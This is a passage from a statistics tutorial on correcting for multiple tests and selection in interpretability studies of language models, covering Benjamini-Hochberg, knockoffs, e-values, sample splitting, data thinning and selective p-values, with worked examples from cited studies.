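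The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the FDR to a chosen level q. Given m p-values, it sorts them from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and keeps the k smallest. Keeping every p-value up to a threshold t produces at most mt false findings on average. If k p-values pass, the false share is therefore roughly mt/k at most, which is no more than q when t is at most kq/m.

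The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure divides these limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests and 10.3 for 16,384.

The table applies all three at the 0.05 level to ten invented p-values, which could come from replacing ten different words.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
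| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0041 | 0.0050 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0062 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.0050 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.1800 | 0.0050 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.4400 | 0.0050 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.7300 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |

Without correction, seven words are significant. Bonferroni keeps three, Benjamini-Yekutieli four and Benjamini-Hochberg six. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the word with the fifth-smallest p-value, even though that p-value is above its own limit, because the sixth is below its limit. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. It keeps four words here and has the same guarantee as Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use plain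 Bonferroni for tests.

### Dependence among tokens and features

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Yekutieli are valid however the tests depend on each other. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests largely repeat one another. If the 16,384 features were copies of 100 distinct ones, a significance threshold of 0.05/100 would be enough.

Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence. Some token scores meet neither condition. In the thought-anchors experiment, for example, neighbouring sentences share a set of continuations, so the chance errors in their estimated effects have a correlation of about −0.5. Benjamini-Yekutieli is valid in this case but yields fewer findings.

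Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) write in *Panning for Gold* that the FDR of Benjamini-Hochberg usually stays below its target in practice, even with dependent tests. They are more concerned that the share of false findings can vary widely around its average. In an extreme example, 1,000 features with no effect are so strongly correlated that they all have the same p-value. Benjamini-Hochberg then reports nothing in 95 percent of datasets and all 1,000 features in the other 5 percent. The FDR meets its 5 percent target, even though every finding is false whenever the procedure reports any.

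All these corrections also assume that each p-value is valid by itself. In the earlier example of 50,000 tokens from 100 responses, the true standard error was 5.1 times the naive one, so an estimate that appears to be 4.7 standard errors from zero would really be 0.9 away. About 36 percent of irrelevant features would pass the Bonferroni limit, or nearly 5,900 of the 16,384. The researcher has to correct for dependence within responses before correcting for the number of tests.

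### Importance as a hypothesis test

Many importance scores, such as attention weights, don't come with p-values. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, obtain them by comparing the model's output with its output when something uninformative replaces part of the input. Their Interpretability Randomization Test has four steps:

1. Compute a statistic t from the model's output on the original input, such as the probability of a positive review.
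2. Replace one word with a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the other words, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this K times.
3. Count how many of the K values are at least as large as t, add 1, and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value.
4. Do the same for every word, then apply Benjamini-Hochberg, or Benjamini-Yekutieli if the dependence is unknown.

The null hypothesis is that the original output is no more extreme than expected if the word had come from the replacement distribution. Burns and colleagues considered a more familiar null hypothesis, that the output is independent of the word given all the other words. They decided against using it because a neural network's output is a fixed function of its input. Nearly any change to a word changes the output slightly, so that null hypothesis is always false.

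In their version, whether a word counts as important depends on the replacement distribution. If a language model predicted missing words perfectly, the original word would be another draw from its predictions, and the null hypothesis would be true for every word in every review, even "terrible". The distribution therefore has to be less informative than a perfect model of the text. A predictable word also can't be significant, because drawing the same word again gives the same output and counts towards the p-value. In the invented response from the first section, "Wait" had about the entropy of six equally likely tokens. If the replacements were drawn from those six, the p-value for "Wait" would be at least about 0.17, however much the word affects the answer.

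The test also takes a lot of computation. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), which is about 0.01 for 100 draws. In a response with 500 tokens, no token would then be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 unless at least 100 tokens reached that minimum. If only one token were important, detecting it would take 9,999 draws per token, or about 5 million runs of the model.

The One-Shot Feature Test avoids this by drawing only one replacement per word. It subtracts the replacement's statistic from the original word's. The null hypothesis is slightly narrower: the original and the replacement produce outputs with the same distribution. Under this null, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance, and the test uses this estimate to set its threshold.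 This provably controls the FDR if the differences are independent.

In simulations with a target FDR of 20 percent, the actual rate was at most 13.9 percent for the randomization test and 21.2 percent for the one-shot test. Power varied much more. Both tests found over 90 percent of the important inputs in a neural network with independent inputs, but almost none in a model with sharp thresholds and correlated inputs.

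Burns and colleagues then applied the one-shot test to 95,518 words in 1,000 film reviews, with a target false discovery rate of 15 percent. It selected about 4 percent of the words, often ones with strong sentiment, such as "terrible" and "wonderful". Because the words in a review are not independent, the bound they prove is the target multiplied by the largest number of words tested in any review. The average review had about 96 words, so the bound is at least 14, which guarantees nothing because the rate can't exceed 1. The selection may still be accurate, but the evidence for that comes from the simulations.

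Poor replacements can also cause false findings. In a photograph of an airship, one test of an image classifier selected a patch of empty sky as important because the software had filled in that patch unrealistically.

### How knockoffs work

Model-X knockoffs, introduced by Candès and colleagues, control the FDR without p-values. The method compares each feature with a synthetic counterpart that serves as its control.

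1. **Construction.** The researcher generates a knockoff for every feature without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff therefore has the same correlations with the other features as its original does, but contains no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide.
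2. **Statistic.** She fits one model that predicts the outcome from all features and knockoffs together. For feature j, she computes W_j, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff's coefficient. If the feature is irrelevant, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative.
3. **Threshold.** She chooses the smallest t for which (1 + the number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (the number with W_j ≥ t) is at most q, and keeps the features with W_j ≥ t.

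The count of negative values in the third step estimates the number of false findings. Because the method adds 1 to this count, it can't report fewer than 1/q findings unless it reports none. With q = 0.1, the minimum is ten, so it can't report one feature by itself as important.

A feature counts as irrelevant if the outcome is independent of it given all the other features. An irrelevant feature can still be correlated with the outcome, for example if it is active only because an important feature is active. Candès and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which an outcome occurs when exactly one of two coin flips is heads. Both flips are relevant because together they determine the outcome, but neither is correlated with it on its own.

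### Knockoffs applied to sparse-autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoder features from the language model Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and the outcome was whether each sentence was positive or negative. Enkhbayar tested the 512 features with the highest average activity, out of 32,768. This choice didn't use the sentiment labels, so it introduced no selection bias. At a target FDR of 10 percent, the method selected 129 features. The threshold rule implies that at most 11 features had values of W_j at or below the negative of the threshold.

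The guarantee depends on the distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the activations were normally distributed, but that assumption is not credible for a sparse autoencoder. The feature with the third-highest W_j is active on only 5.2 percent of sentences and exactly zero on the rest. A knockoff drawn from a normal distribution is practically never exactly zero, so swapping it with the real feature would change the joint distribution.

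How much this matters is uncertain. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the FDR rises by an amount that depends on the error in each feature's assumed distribution given the other features. They measure this error with a form of KL divergence, which is infinite when the assumed distribution gives zero probability to a value that occurs, so their bound gives no guarantee here. They also cite simulations with heavy-tailed features where matching only the means and correlations failed to control the FDR. By contrast, *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) describes the procedure as remarkably robust to errors in the assumed distribution, though it calls it "a very strong assumption" that one can approximate the features' distribution very well. *ARK* (2023) cites six studies as overwhelming empirical evidence of such robustness. None of this evidence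 concerns sparse-autoencoder features. Enkhbayar could have checked robustness directly by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few known features, and counting how many irrelevant features the method selected.

The paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. The average W_j of the selected features is 5.4 times the average absolute value among the rejected ones, which Enkhbayar compares with a typical standard of 2 to 3. But selecting the largest values creates a gap even when there is no signal. Keeping the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of 2.0. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4 percent was also measured on the same sentences used to fit it.

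Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 percent of the tested features carry information about sentiment and 75 percent don't. The 75 percent figure doesn't follow, because a test can miss real effects. Two features that represent nearly the same thing could both fail the test, since neither adds much once the other is included. The tests also used the human label as the outcome rather than the model's output, so even a correctly selected feature may have no role in what the model writes.

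### Searching for behaviours

AI developers increasingly use language models to search other models for unexpected behaviours. A claim about behaviour can be stated as a hypothesis, such as "when asked for a cat in a kitchen, the model draws an orange cat less than 40 percent of the time" or "responses with 'Wait' are more often correct". The search raises a new difficulty because the searching model generates hypotheses as it goes, so nobody knows in advance how many it will test.

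In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried five methods in which an AI agent judges for itself which behaviours are real. They retested each reported behaviour with 100 new queries and estimated false discovery rates of roughly 40 to 95 percent.

Their remedy replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds, so a large e-value is evidence that the null hypothesis is false. E-values from successive batches of queries can be multiplied, which lets the agent return to a promising hypothesis later. Repeating an ordinary test until the p-value is small would invalidate the test.

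The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, called e-BH, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(kα), and keeps the top k. It controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values. Madras and colleagues used half the queries to find behaviours and the other half to test them with e-BH. The FDR fell to around the target of 10 percent, but the methods found 36 percent fewer true behaviours on average for the same number of queries.

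Part of the loss of power comes from converting p-values to e-values. One allowed formula, e = 0.5/√p, turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of only 5. With 20 hypotheses and α = 0.1, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000006. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005. Madras and colleagues used a boosted version of e-BH that recovers some of this power.

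Having to fix m in advance also reduces power. If the researcher allows for 100 hypotheses and the agent tests 25, the required e-values are four times as high as necessary. The paper's new method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. That number could depend on lucky results, so DISCO restricts what the agent learns. In its standard form, the agent sees only whether the evidence for each hypothesis is weak, intermediate or strong, and it can't return to a hypothesis after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50. Across two text tasks and three image tasks, DISCO found more true behaviours than the other methods with an FDR guarantee. In these experiments, the guarantee held with a probability of about 97 percent.

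A behaviour that passes may still depend on how the agent wrote the queries. The retests used the same kind of queries, so the estimated false discovery rates don't measure this dependence.

### Which tests belong to the family

A researcher who tests 16,384 features in one layer may also have tried 12 layers and four importance scores. If she would have reported a striking feature from any of these searches, they all belong to one family of 786,432 tests. Bonferroni then requires an estimate of at least 5.4 standard errors, instead of the 4.7 required for a single layer and score. The threshold rises only slightly because normal distributions have thin tails.

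Correcting each layer separately controls the false discovery rate within each layer, but not across all of them. Suppose one of the 12 layers contains real effects and the other 11 don't. If the layers are independent and Benjamini-Hochberg is applied at 0.05 in each, there is a 43 percent chance of a false finding in at least one of the 11. This is a problem if the paper's conclusion is about which layers contain relevant features. If a researcher tried several thresholds and reported the one that gave the clearest result, the correction should also account for the others. Neighbouring thresholds select mostly the same tokens, so their tests are strongly correlated and Bonferroni will be too strict, but ignoring the other thresholds would be too lenient.

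*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests by the claims they support. Its main family has 16 tests, one for each combination of two backends, two models and four datasets. Seven are significant without correction and six after Holm's method. The paper also reports 24 tests with one component of its score removed and, for each of the 16 combinations, a sweep over 63 subsets of components. Excluding these from the main family is reasonable if they only check the robustness of a score chosen beforehand. If the sweep had been used to choose the score, they would belong in the family.

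With Benjamini-Hochberg, adding tests to a family can make the correction less strict. A p-value of 0.03 fails if the other nine in its family are large. If 90 tests of obvious effects with p-values near zero are added, it ranks 91st of 100 and passes, because the limit at that rank is 0.0455. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026), which studies models trained on gene activity, corrects 95 tests from the whole study together and keeps 63. The limit for the 63rd p-value is 0.033, not much stricter than the uncorrected 0.05, and some of the other p-values are below 10⁻⁵⁰. Using a single study-wide family is transparent, but an FDR of 5 percent over such a list gives little assurance about its weakest findings.

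Correcting for multiple tests offers no protection if the family of tests is chosen after seeing the results. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), about models that make predictions from tables, adds a joint Benjamini-Hochberg check of its 30 headline findings at the 0.05 level, and all 30 pass. This was guaranteed, because the procedure's limit for the largest p-value is 0.05 itself, so a list of results already significant at that level always passes in full, whatever the researchers left off it. The paper's main analysis is sounder because it corrects within families that include non-significant results, though even a well-defined family can include only the analyses that someone recorded.

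### What correction leaves undone

Correcting for many tests changes which findings a paper reports but not their estimated sizes. Burns and colleagues' suggestion that multiple testing avoids the winner's curse is true only of the decision about whether an effect exists. Stricter thresholds inflate the surviving estimates more. If a feature's true effect is 3 standard errors, the estimates that pass the uncorrected threshold of 1.96 are too large by 0.27 standard errors on average. Those that pass the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features are too large by 2.1 on average, which puts the average reported effect about 70 percent above the true one.

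Wider intervals can partly correct for selection. After Benjamini-Hochberg at level q keeps R of m findings, the researcher can report intervals with a coverage of 1 − Rq/m, which is 97 percent for the six words in the table. If the estimates are independent, on average at most 5 percent of the reported intervals will miss their targets. The intervals are still centred on inflated estimates, and they don't have conditional coverage for each word.

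A correction also can't fix a null hypothesis that is irrelevant to the claim. The earlier association between high-entropy tokens and wrong answers came only from the difficulty of the questions, but with enough data it would remain significant after any correction in this section.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how far such associations can be from causal effects. They selected features in four language models with an importance test based only on observed activations, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each task. They computed how much the model's output would respond to a small change along each feature's direction. The median response was only 3 to 5 percent of what a regression on the feature's activations predicted.

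In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd raised it from 34.9 to 40.3 percent. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, but they also compared whole sets of features on new prompts. In three of the four models, removing features chosen by their estimated causal effect changed the output more than removing features chosen by the corrected importance test. In the fourth, Gemma-2-2B, the corrected test did better.

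## Splitting the data: choosing on one part and testing on another

The corrections in the previous section require a list of everything the researcher might have tested. If she noticed "Wait" while reading responses, she has no such list. She can instead use sample splitting, which doesn't require one. She divides her data into two independent parts, searches the first in any way she likes, and tests what she found on the second.

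### Why splitting works and what it costs

Once the researcher has finished with the first part, her target is fixed. The second part is independent of everything that led to the choice, so an ordinary 95 percent interval computed from it contains the true value 95 percent of the time. This holds for every first part that leads to the same target, so the interval has conditional coverage. The argument doesn't depend on the selection rule, so, as *Inference conditional on selection* points out, the search can be an informal exploration that nobody wrote down. Fithian and colleagues compare splitting to ordinary science, in which one experiment suggests a hypothesis and the next tests it. Geneticists, for example, often use one group of people to find promising places in the genome and another group to confirm them.

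Halving the data multiplies the standard error by √2, or about 1.4. In the experiment on "Wait", the interval was ±13 points with 100 continuations per arm and would be about ±18 points with 50.

Splitting also makes the search less reliable. Suppose that replacing "Wait" really changes the success rate by 14 points, that the other 19 replacements do nothing, and that the 20 estimates are independent. "Wait" has the largest estimate in 59 percent of studies when the search uses all the data, but in only 38 percent when it uses half. The other half then gives a significant result 32 percent of the time, so the researcher would find and confirm the effect in 12 percent of studies. A Bonferroni test of all 20 positions on the full data would detect it in 18 percent, so splitting isn't always the most powerful choice when the candidates are known. The advantage of splitting over Bonferroni here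 is that the estimate from the second half is unbiased.

This loss is much easier to avoid with a language model, because the researcher can sample new continuations. She could use all 4,000 continuations (200 at each of 20 positions) for the search and then draw 800 new ones at the selected position. This takes 20 percent more computation and raises the chance of finding and confirming the effect to about 58 percent.

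When new data are expensive, a researcher has to decide how much to hold back for testing. If she uses three quarters of the data for the search, the standard error of the final estimate is twice what it would be with all the data. Rare features are especially hard to test this way. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features on text that was not used to choose them. The twelve features that first looked most selective could hardly be tested, because their top tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text.

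### What to split

The two parts have to be independent, so a random split of tokens doesn't work. Consider again responses of 500 tokens in which any two scores have a correlation of 0.05. If half of each response's tokens go into each part, the averages of the two parts have a correlation of

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/250) = 0.93.

Nearly all of the error in one part therefore appears in the other. For a word that occurs ten times in each half of every response, the correlation is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95/10), or 0.34, well above the 0.13 that was enough to make 50 selected tokens look significant in the earlier calculation. Searching on the beginning of each response and testing on the end doesn't help either, because the end depends on the beginning.

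Two studies of probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) show how misleading such leakage can be. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset in which each example has two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training data and the other in the test data. The probe's accuracy was 24 percent, far below chance, because it gave each test example the label of its near-copy. Accuracy was 56 percent when both versions were kept on the same side of the split. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), the same mistake produced one probe with 84.5 percent accuracy and another with 21.75 percent. The researchers now check that no pair is divided between the training and test data. Tokens from one response usually have the same label, such as whether the final answer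 was right, so leakage between them would tend to raise accuracy and be harder to notice.

The choice of unit also determines what the test can show:

| What is new in the test part | What the test can support |
|---|---|
| Other tokens from the same responses | Nothing new, because the errors are shared |
| Continuations from the same position | An effect at that position in that response |
| Responses to the same prompts | A pattern in the model's responses to those prompts |
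| Prompts from the same source | A pattern across prompts of that kind |
| A different kind of prompt | A pattern that extends beyond the original source |

Many datasets contain prompts made from a few templates. If the same templates appear in both parts, the test can't show whether a finding would hold for a new template. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects features by how they respond to several types of change in a prompt, then keeps the selection fixed for two separate tests. One uses new examples of the same types of change, and the other uses a type left out of the selection. On new examples of the same types, the difference under study had the expected sign in all 27 autoencoders.

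### Retesting a position, a word list or a rule

A finding about a single token in one response, such as the seventh, has to be retested with new continuations from the same place in that response. A second set of prompts contains no information about that token, because it exists only in the original response. The sentences that Bogdan and colleagues marked in their plots for a significant change in the success rate would need such a retest. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites earlier work in which much of the apparent variation from token to token was sampling noise.

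Sampling new continuations can confirm that the success rate changes at a position, but not why it changes. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* also compared continuing a partial response with starting from scratch, using the same total number of generated tokens. Starting from scratch failed to reproduce the value of the partial response in only 1 of 178 cases.

A word list is easier to retest, because anyone can find "So" and "Wait" in new responses without computing a score. The researcher writes down the list, collects responses to new prompts and compares what happens with and without the words. The result applies to the model she tested, because even a word like "the" could behave differently in another model. *Oops, Wait* (2026) measured the probability of such words at the start of paragraphs and compared right with wrong reasoning separately for each model.

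Rules for selecting tokens need more care, because applying a rule to new prompts is itself a selection. The earlier rule keeps tokens whose estimated effect, based on four continuations per arm, is at least 50 percentage points. Even if no token has any effect, this rule will still select tokens on the second set of prompts, with the same inflated effects as on the first, so a false finding would replicate. To avoid this, the researcher needs one batch of continuations on the second set of prompts to apply the rule and another to measure the effect. An entropy threshold doesn't have this problem because it doesn't select tokens by their estimated effect.

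### Tuning on the test part

A split is useful only if the test part has no influence on the choices. The easiest way to break this condition is to try several thresholds or layers on the test part and report the best. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80 percent at each of 12 layers. With 200 test examples, the best-scoring layer will on average appear 4.6 points better than it is if the errors are independent, and 1.5 points better if their correlation is 0.9.

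The actual bias varies a lot. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined models trained on electrical recordings of the brain. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the best reported score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer but did worse once the researchers chose the layer on separate validation data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers of language models and found an average bias of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. A researcher can't know beforehand how large the bias will be in her own study.

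One solution is to split the data into three parts and use one of them for tuning. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* divided 1,200 text sequences into 60 percent for training the autoencoder, 20 percent for scoring features and 20 percent for testing their effects. Another solution is to tune by cross-validation within the training data, which means splitting that data into several parts and using each in turn as the test part. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) did this to choose among 32 layers.

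The choice of setting can change a study's main conclusion. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) altered a model's activations at one place and asked the model where the change was. At one fixed setting, a probe located the change 83.1 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 37.7 percent of the time. But the model reached 89.6 percent when the researchers chose the setting where it was most accurate. They chose that setting using two random seeds and measured accuracy on a third, so the selection did not inflate the 89.6 percent figure. They disclose that they picked the fixed setting after looking at the results for all settings.

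Repeated use of the same test part has a similar effect. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) improved the software around a language model by trying edits and keeping the successful ones. Three of the accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when remeasured. If the first scores had remained the standard for later edits, a harmless edit would have looked harmful. A researcher who keeps adjusting a token rule until it passes on her held-out prompts would likewise get an inflated score on those prompts.

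### Attention heads on two halves of a dataset

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) is a small study that shows what a split can and can't establish. Huang looked for attention heads that help GPT-2 small copy a word. Each example listed four words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples and assigned half to discovery and half to testing before computing any effects. Huang scored each of the model's 144 heads by how much the log-probability of the correct word dropped when the head's contribution was set to zero.

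The ranking of the heads was almost the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The five heads with the largest effects in the discovery half had an average effect of 0.412 in the held-out half (95 percent interval 0.353 to 0.474), so removing one of them typically cut the probability of the correct word by about a third. Huang compared this average with those of 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets had an average effect as large as that of the selected heads.

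The ranking was so stable that the top five heads were bound to beat random heads on the second half, so the two results are largely the same evidence. They show that chance in sampling the examples had little effect on which heads were selected. But all the examples came from one generator, so the split can't show whether the heads matter for copying in ordinary text.

The evidence did not support the claim that these heads are specialised for copying. Huang also measured their effect on simple arithmetic and subtracted it from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, which implies that removing the heads lowered the log-probability of arithmetic answers by 0.273, about two thirds as much as for copying. Random sets of heads had a difference at least as large in about 8 percent of draws (p = 0.078). A larger run with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to report whatever the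 outcome, gave a difference of 0.056 and a p-value of 0.274. The same test gave p = 0.001 in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, so heads may be specialised for copying in that model but not in the first.

Huang also found a programming error that splitting the data would not have corrected, because it affects both halves in the same way. A natural way to program the removal of a head acts only after the model has mixed the outputs of all heads. The resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two sets of scores had no top-five heads in common.

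### Replication in a second model

The heads all belonged to one trained model. A researcher can train a second model on other data to check whether a pattern depends on the training data. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) turned this idea into a method called LENS. It looks for interactions between input variables, such as a car's age and brand in a model that predicts insurance claims. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

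The method has four steps:

1. Split the data into discovery, confirmation and evaluation parts. Train one model on the first part and another of the same type on the second.
2. For each pair of variables, make a table of a model's average prediction at every combination of their values. From each cell, subtract its row's mean and its column's mean, then add the overall mean. If the two effects simply add up, every cell becomes zero, so whatever remains is the interaction.
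3. Compare the tables of the two models by multiplying matching cells, adding the products and dividing by the sum of squares in the discovery table. The resulting replication ratio is 1 if the second model reproduces the pattern exactly and 0 if it contains none of it.
4. Test whether the reproduced pattern is strong enough to matter, using the evaluation data and one Benjamini-Yekutieli correction for all pairs.

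In data on French car insurance, the strongest interaction in the discovery model was between a car's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78 percent of it. The interaction between a car's age and the region ranked fifth out of 36, so someone who kept the five strongest pairs would have reported it. LENS rejected it because the second model reproduced only 3 percent of it.

Gao and Sun also tested LENS on artificial data with three real interactions among 1,225 pairs. LENS returned exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs. When they removed the second model and kept only the minimum strength, the list grew to about six pairs, half of them false.

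Replication removes errors that arise separately in each model, but not errors that both models make. In artificial data with no interactions, two separately trained neural networks had such similar faint patterns that, without a fixed minimum strength, the method kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs of variables. Setting the minimum at 2 percent of the spread of the predictions removed nearly all of them, but this doesn't help with stronger shared errors. When some variables were close copies of the ones that really interacted, LENS with decision trees returned two false pairs along with the true one in 19 of 20 runs. Gao and Sun argue that the false pairs are real interactions of the fitted models, which is reasonable for a claim about the models but not for one about the world.

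The p-values also treat the two trained models as fixed. With 179,000 evaluation rows, the p-values can be extremely small, but a different split would produce different models. For the pair of driver's claims record and car brand, the replication ratio ranged from 0.08 to 1.00 over five splits. It would therefore be sensible to report how often each pair passes across splits.

Training a second copy of a large language model is usually too expensive. A researcher could instead train two sparse autoencoders on separate text, rather than only changing the seed, and keep the features that appear in both. Even these shared features could be artifacts of the autoencoder method.

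### Data thinning

Some data can't be split. A published table may give only an estimate and a standard error for each token, without the continuations behind them. Splitting also fails when the researcher clusters tokens by their activations. If she clusters only half of them, the other tokens have no group, and assigning them to groups would use the data she meant to keep for the test.

Data thinning instead splits each number into two independent parts by adding random noise. For an estimate Y with a normal distribution, mean μ and known variance σ², she chooses a share ε for selection, draws noise ζ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

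Y₁ = εY + ζ and Y₂ = (1 − ε)Y − ζ.

The parts add up to Y and have means εμ and (1 − ε)μ. Their covariance is zero because the ε(1 − ε)σ² from Y cancels the −ε(1 − ε)σ² from the noise. Since the parts are jointly normal, this makes them independent, so she can select tokens with Y₁ and test them with Y₂.

In the experiment on "Wait", Y was 14 points and σ was 6.6. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the noise drawn is 2 points, Y₁ is 9 and Y₂ is 5. Doubling them restores the original scale and gives two independent estimates of the effect, 18 and 10 points, each with a standard error of 9.3. Halving the number of continuations would lose the same amount of precision. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that sample splitting and thinning are special cases of one method.

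The construction gives independent parts only if the researcher uses the right variance. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* that if she uses s² when the true variance is σ², the two parts have a covariance of ε(1 − ε)(σ² − s²). For ε = 0.5, their correlation is (σ² − s²)/(σ² + s²). A variance that is 20 percent too low gives a correlation of 0.11. If ignoring the dependence among tokens in a response makes her standard error too small by a factor of 5.1, the correlation is 0.93, which is as bad as splitting by token.

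Thinning adds little for most token scores. Entropy has no sampling error to divide. A count of successful continuations has a binomial distribution, and thinning it is equivalent to ordinary splitting, with the continuations assigned at random to two groups. Thinning is more useful for published estimates with reliable standard errors.

This method has an advantage for clustering too, because every token appears in both parts and keeps its group. But Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) found in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* that the noise has to match the variance within each true cluster, which nobody knows before finding the clusters. The overall variance is too large because it includes the distances between clusters. For two equal clusters whose centres are two within-cluster standard deviations apart, it is twice the variance within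 a cluster, and using it gives the two parts a correlation of −1/3 within each cluster. If the algorithm then wrongly cuts one true cluster in two, the test can find a significant difference between the pieces.

### Data fission and data carving

A single right-or-wrong answer can't be thinned into independent parts. *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more general method that allows the parts to be dependent, as long as the researcher knows how they depend on each other. For right-or-wrong answers, she makes a noisy copy by flipping each result with a known probability, selects on the copy, and then analyses the originals given the copy. Suppose the true success rate is 50 percent and she flips 20 percent of the results. Among the answers marked right in the copy, 80 percent really are right. To test whether the true rate is 50 percent, she would therefore have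 to compare the success rate among these answers with 80 percent.

This could suit a benchmark with few questions and one answer to each, because every question contributes to both the search and the test. The analysis is harder than with ordinary splitting, because standard software assumes independence. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2024) criticises the original paper for giving little guidance on the dependent case and works out an approach for logistic regression. Fission and thinning also add randomness, as a random split does, so two researchers with the same data may select different tokens. Huang tried only one random split.

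Data carving, which Fithian and colleagues introduced, recovers some of the information that splitting throws away. The researcher still selects on one part but tests on all the data. For example, she might choose "Wait" because it had the largest effect in the first 50 continuations per arm, then estimate its effect from all 100. Because the first 50 were used to choose "Wait", she computes how the combined estimate would vary among datasets in which "Wait" also had the largest effect in the first 50. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021) applies the same idea to data split by added noise.

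Fithian and colleagues prove that carving is more powerful than splitting under general conditions. But carving requires an exact selection rule and a distribution the researcher can compute, so someone who found "Wait" by reading can't use it. It is feasible when the rule is a threshold or a maximum, if the estimates are approximately normal with known variance. Even then, sampling another batch of continuations is usually simpler.

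## Inference conditional on the selection

Sample splitting keeps some of the data out of the search, whereas conditional inference uses all the data for both the search and the test. It corrects for the search by computing a selective p-value, which compares the observed result only with datasets in which the selection rule would have picked the same target.

### A score just above a threshold

Suppose a researcher tests every token whose standardised score exceeds 2.5, and one token has a score of 3.0. If the token has no effect, the chance of a score of at least 3.0 is 0.00135, which is the ordinary one-sided p-value. But she would never have tested this token if its score had been below 2.5. The chance of passing the threshold is 0.00621, so the selective p-value is

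P(Z ≥ 3.0 | Z > 2.5) = 0.00135 / 0.00621 = 0.22.

Of 100,000 irrelevant tokens, about 621 would pass, and 135 of those would score 3.0 or more. A score of 3.0 is therefore not unusual among irrelevant tokens that pass. A token would need a score of 3.42 to reach a selective p-value of 0.05.

Among irrelevant tokens that pass, 5 percent have a selective p-value below 0.05. If several tokens pass, the researcher still has to correct for multiple tests. Out of 1,000 independent irrelevant tokens, about six would pass, and a Bonferroni correction of their selective p-values requires a score of 3.88. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 tokens requires 3.89, so conditioning barely lowers the required score. If 50 tokens pass because many effects are real, conditioning requires a higher score, 4.37. The main advantage of conditioning is that it also gives a valid interval for each selected token.

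### The truncated normal for a winner

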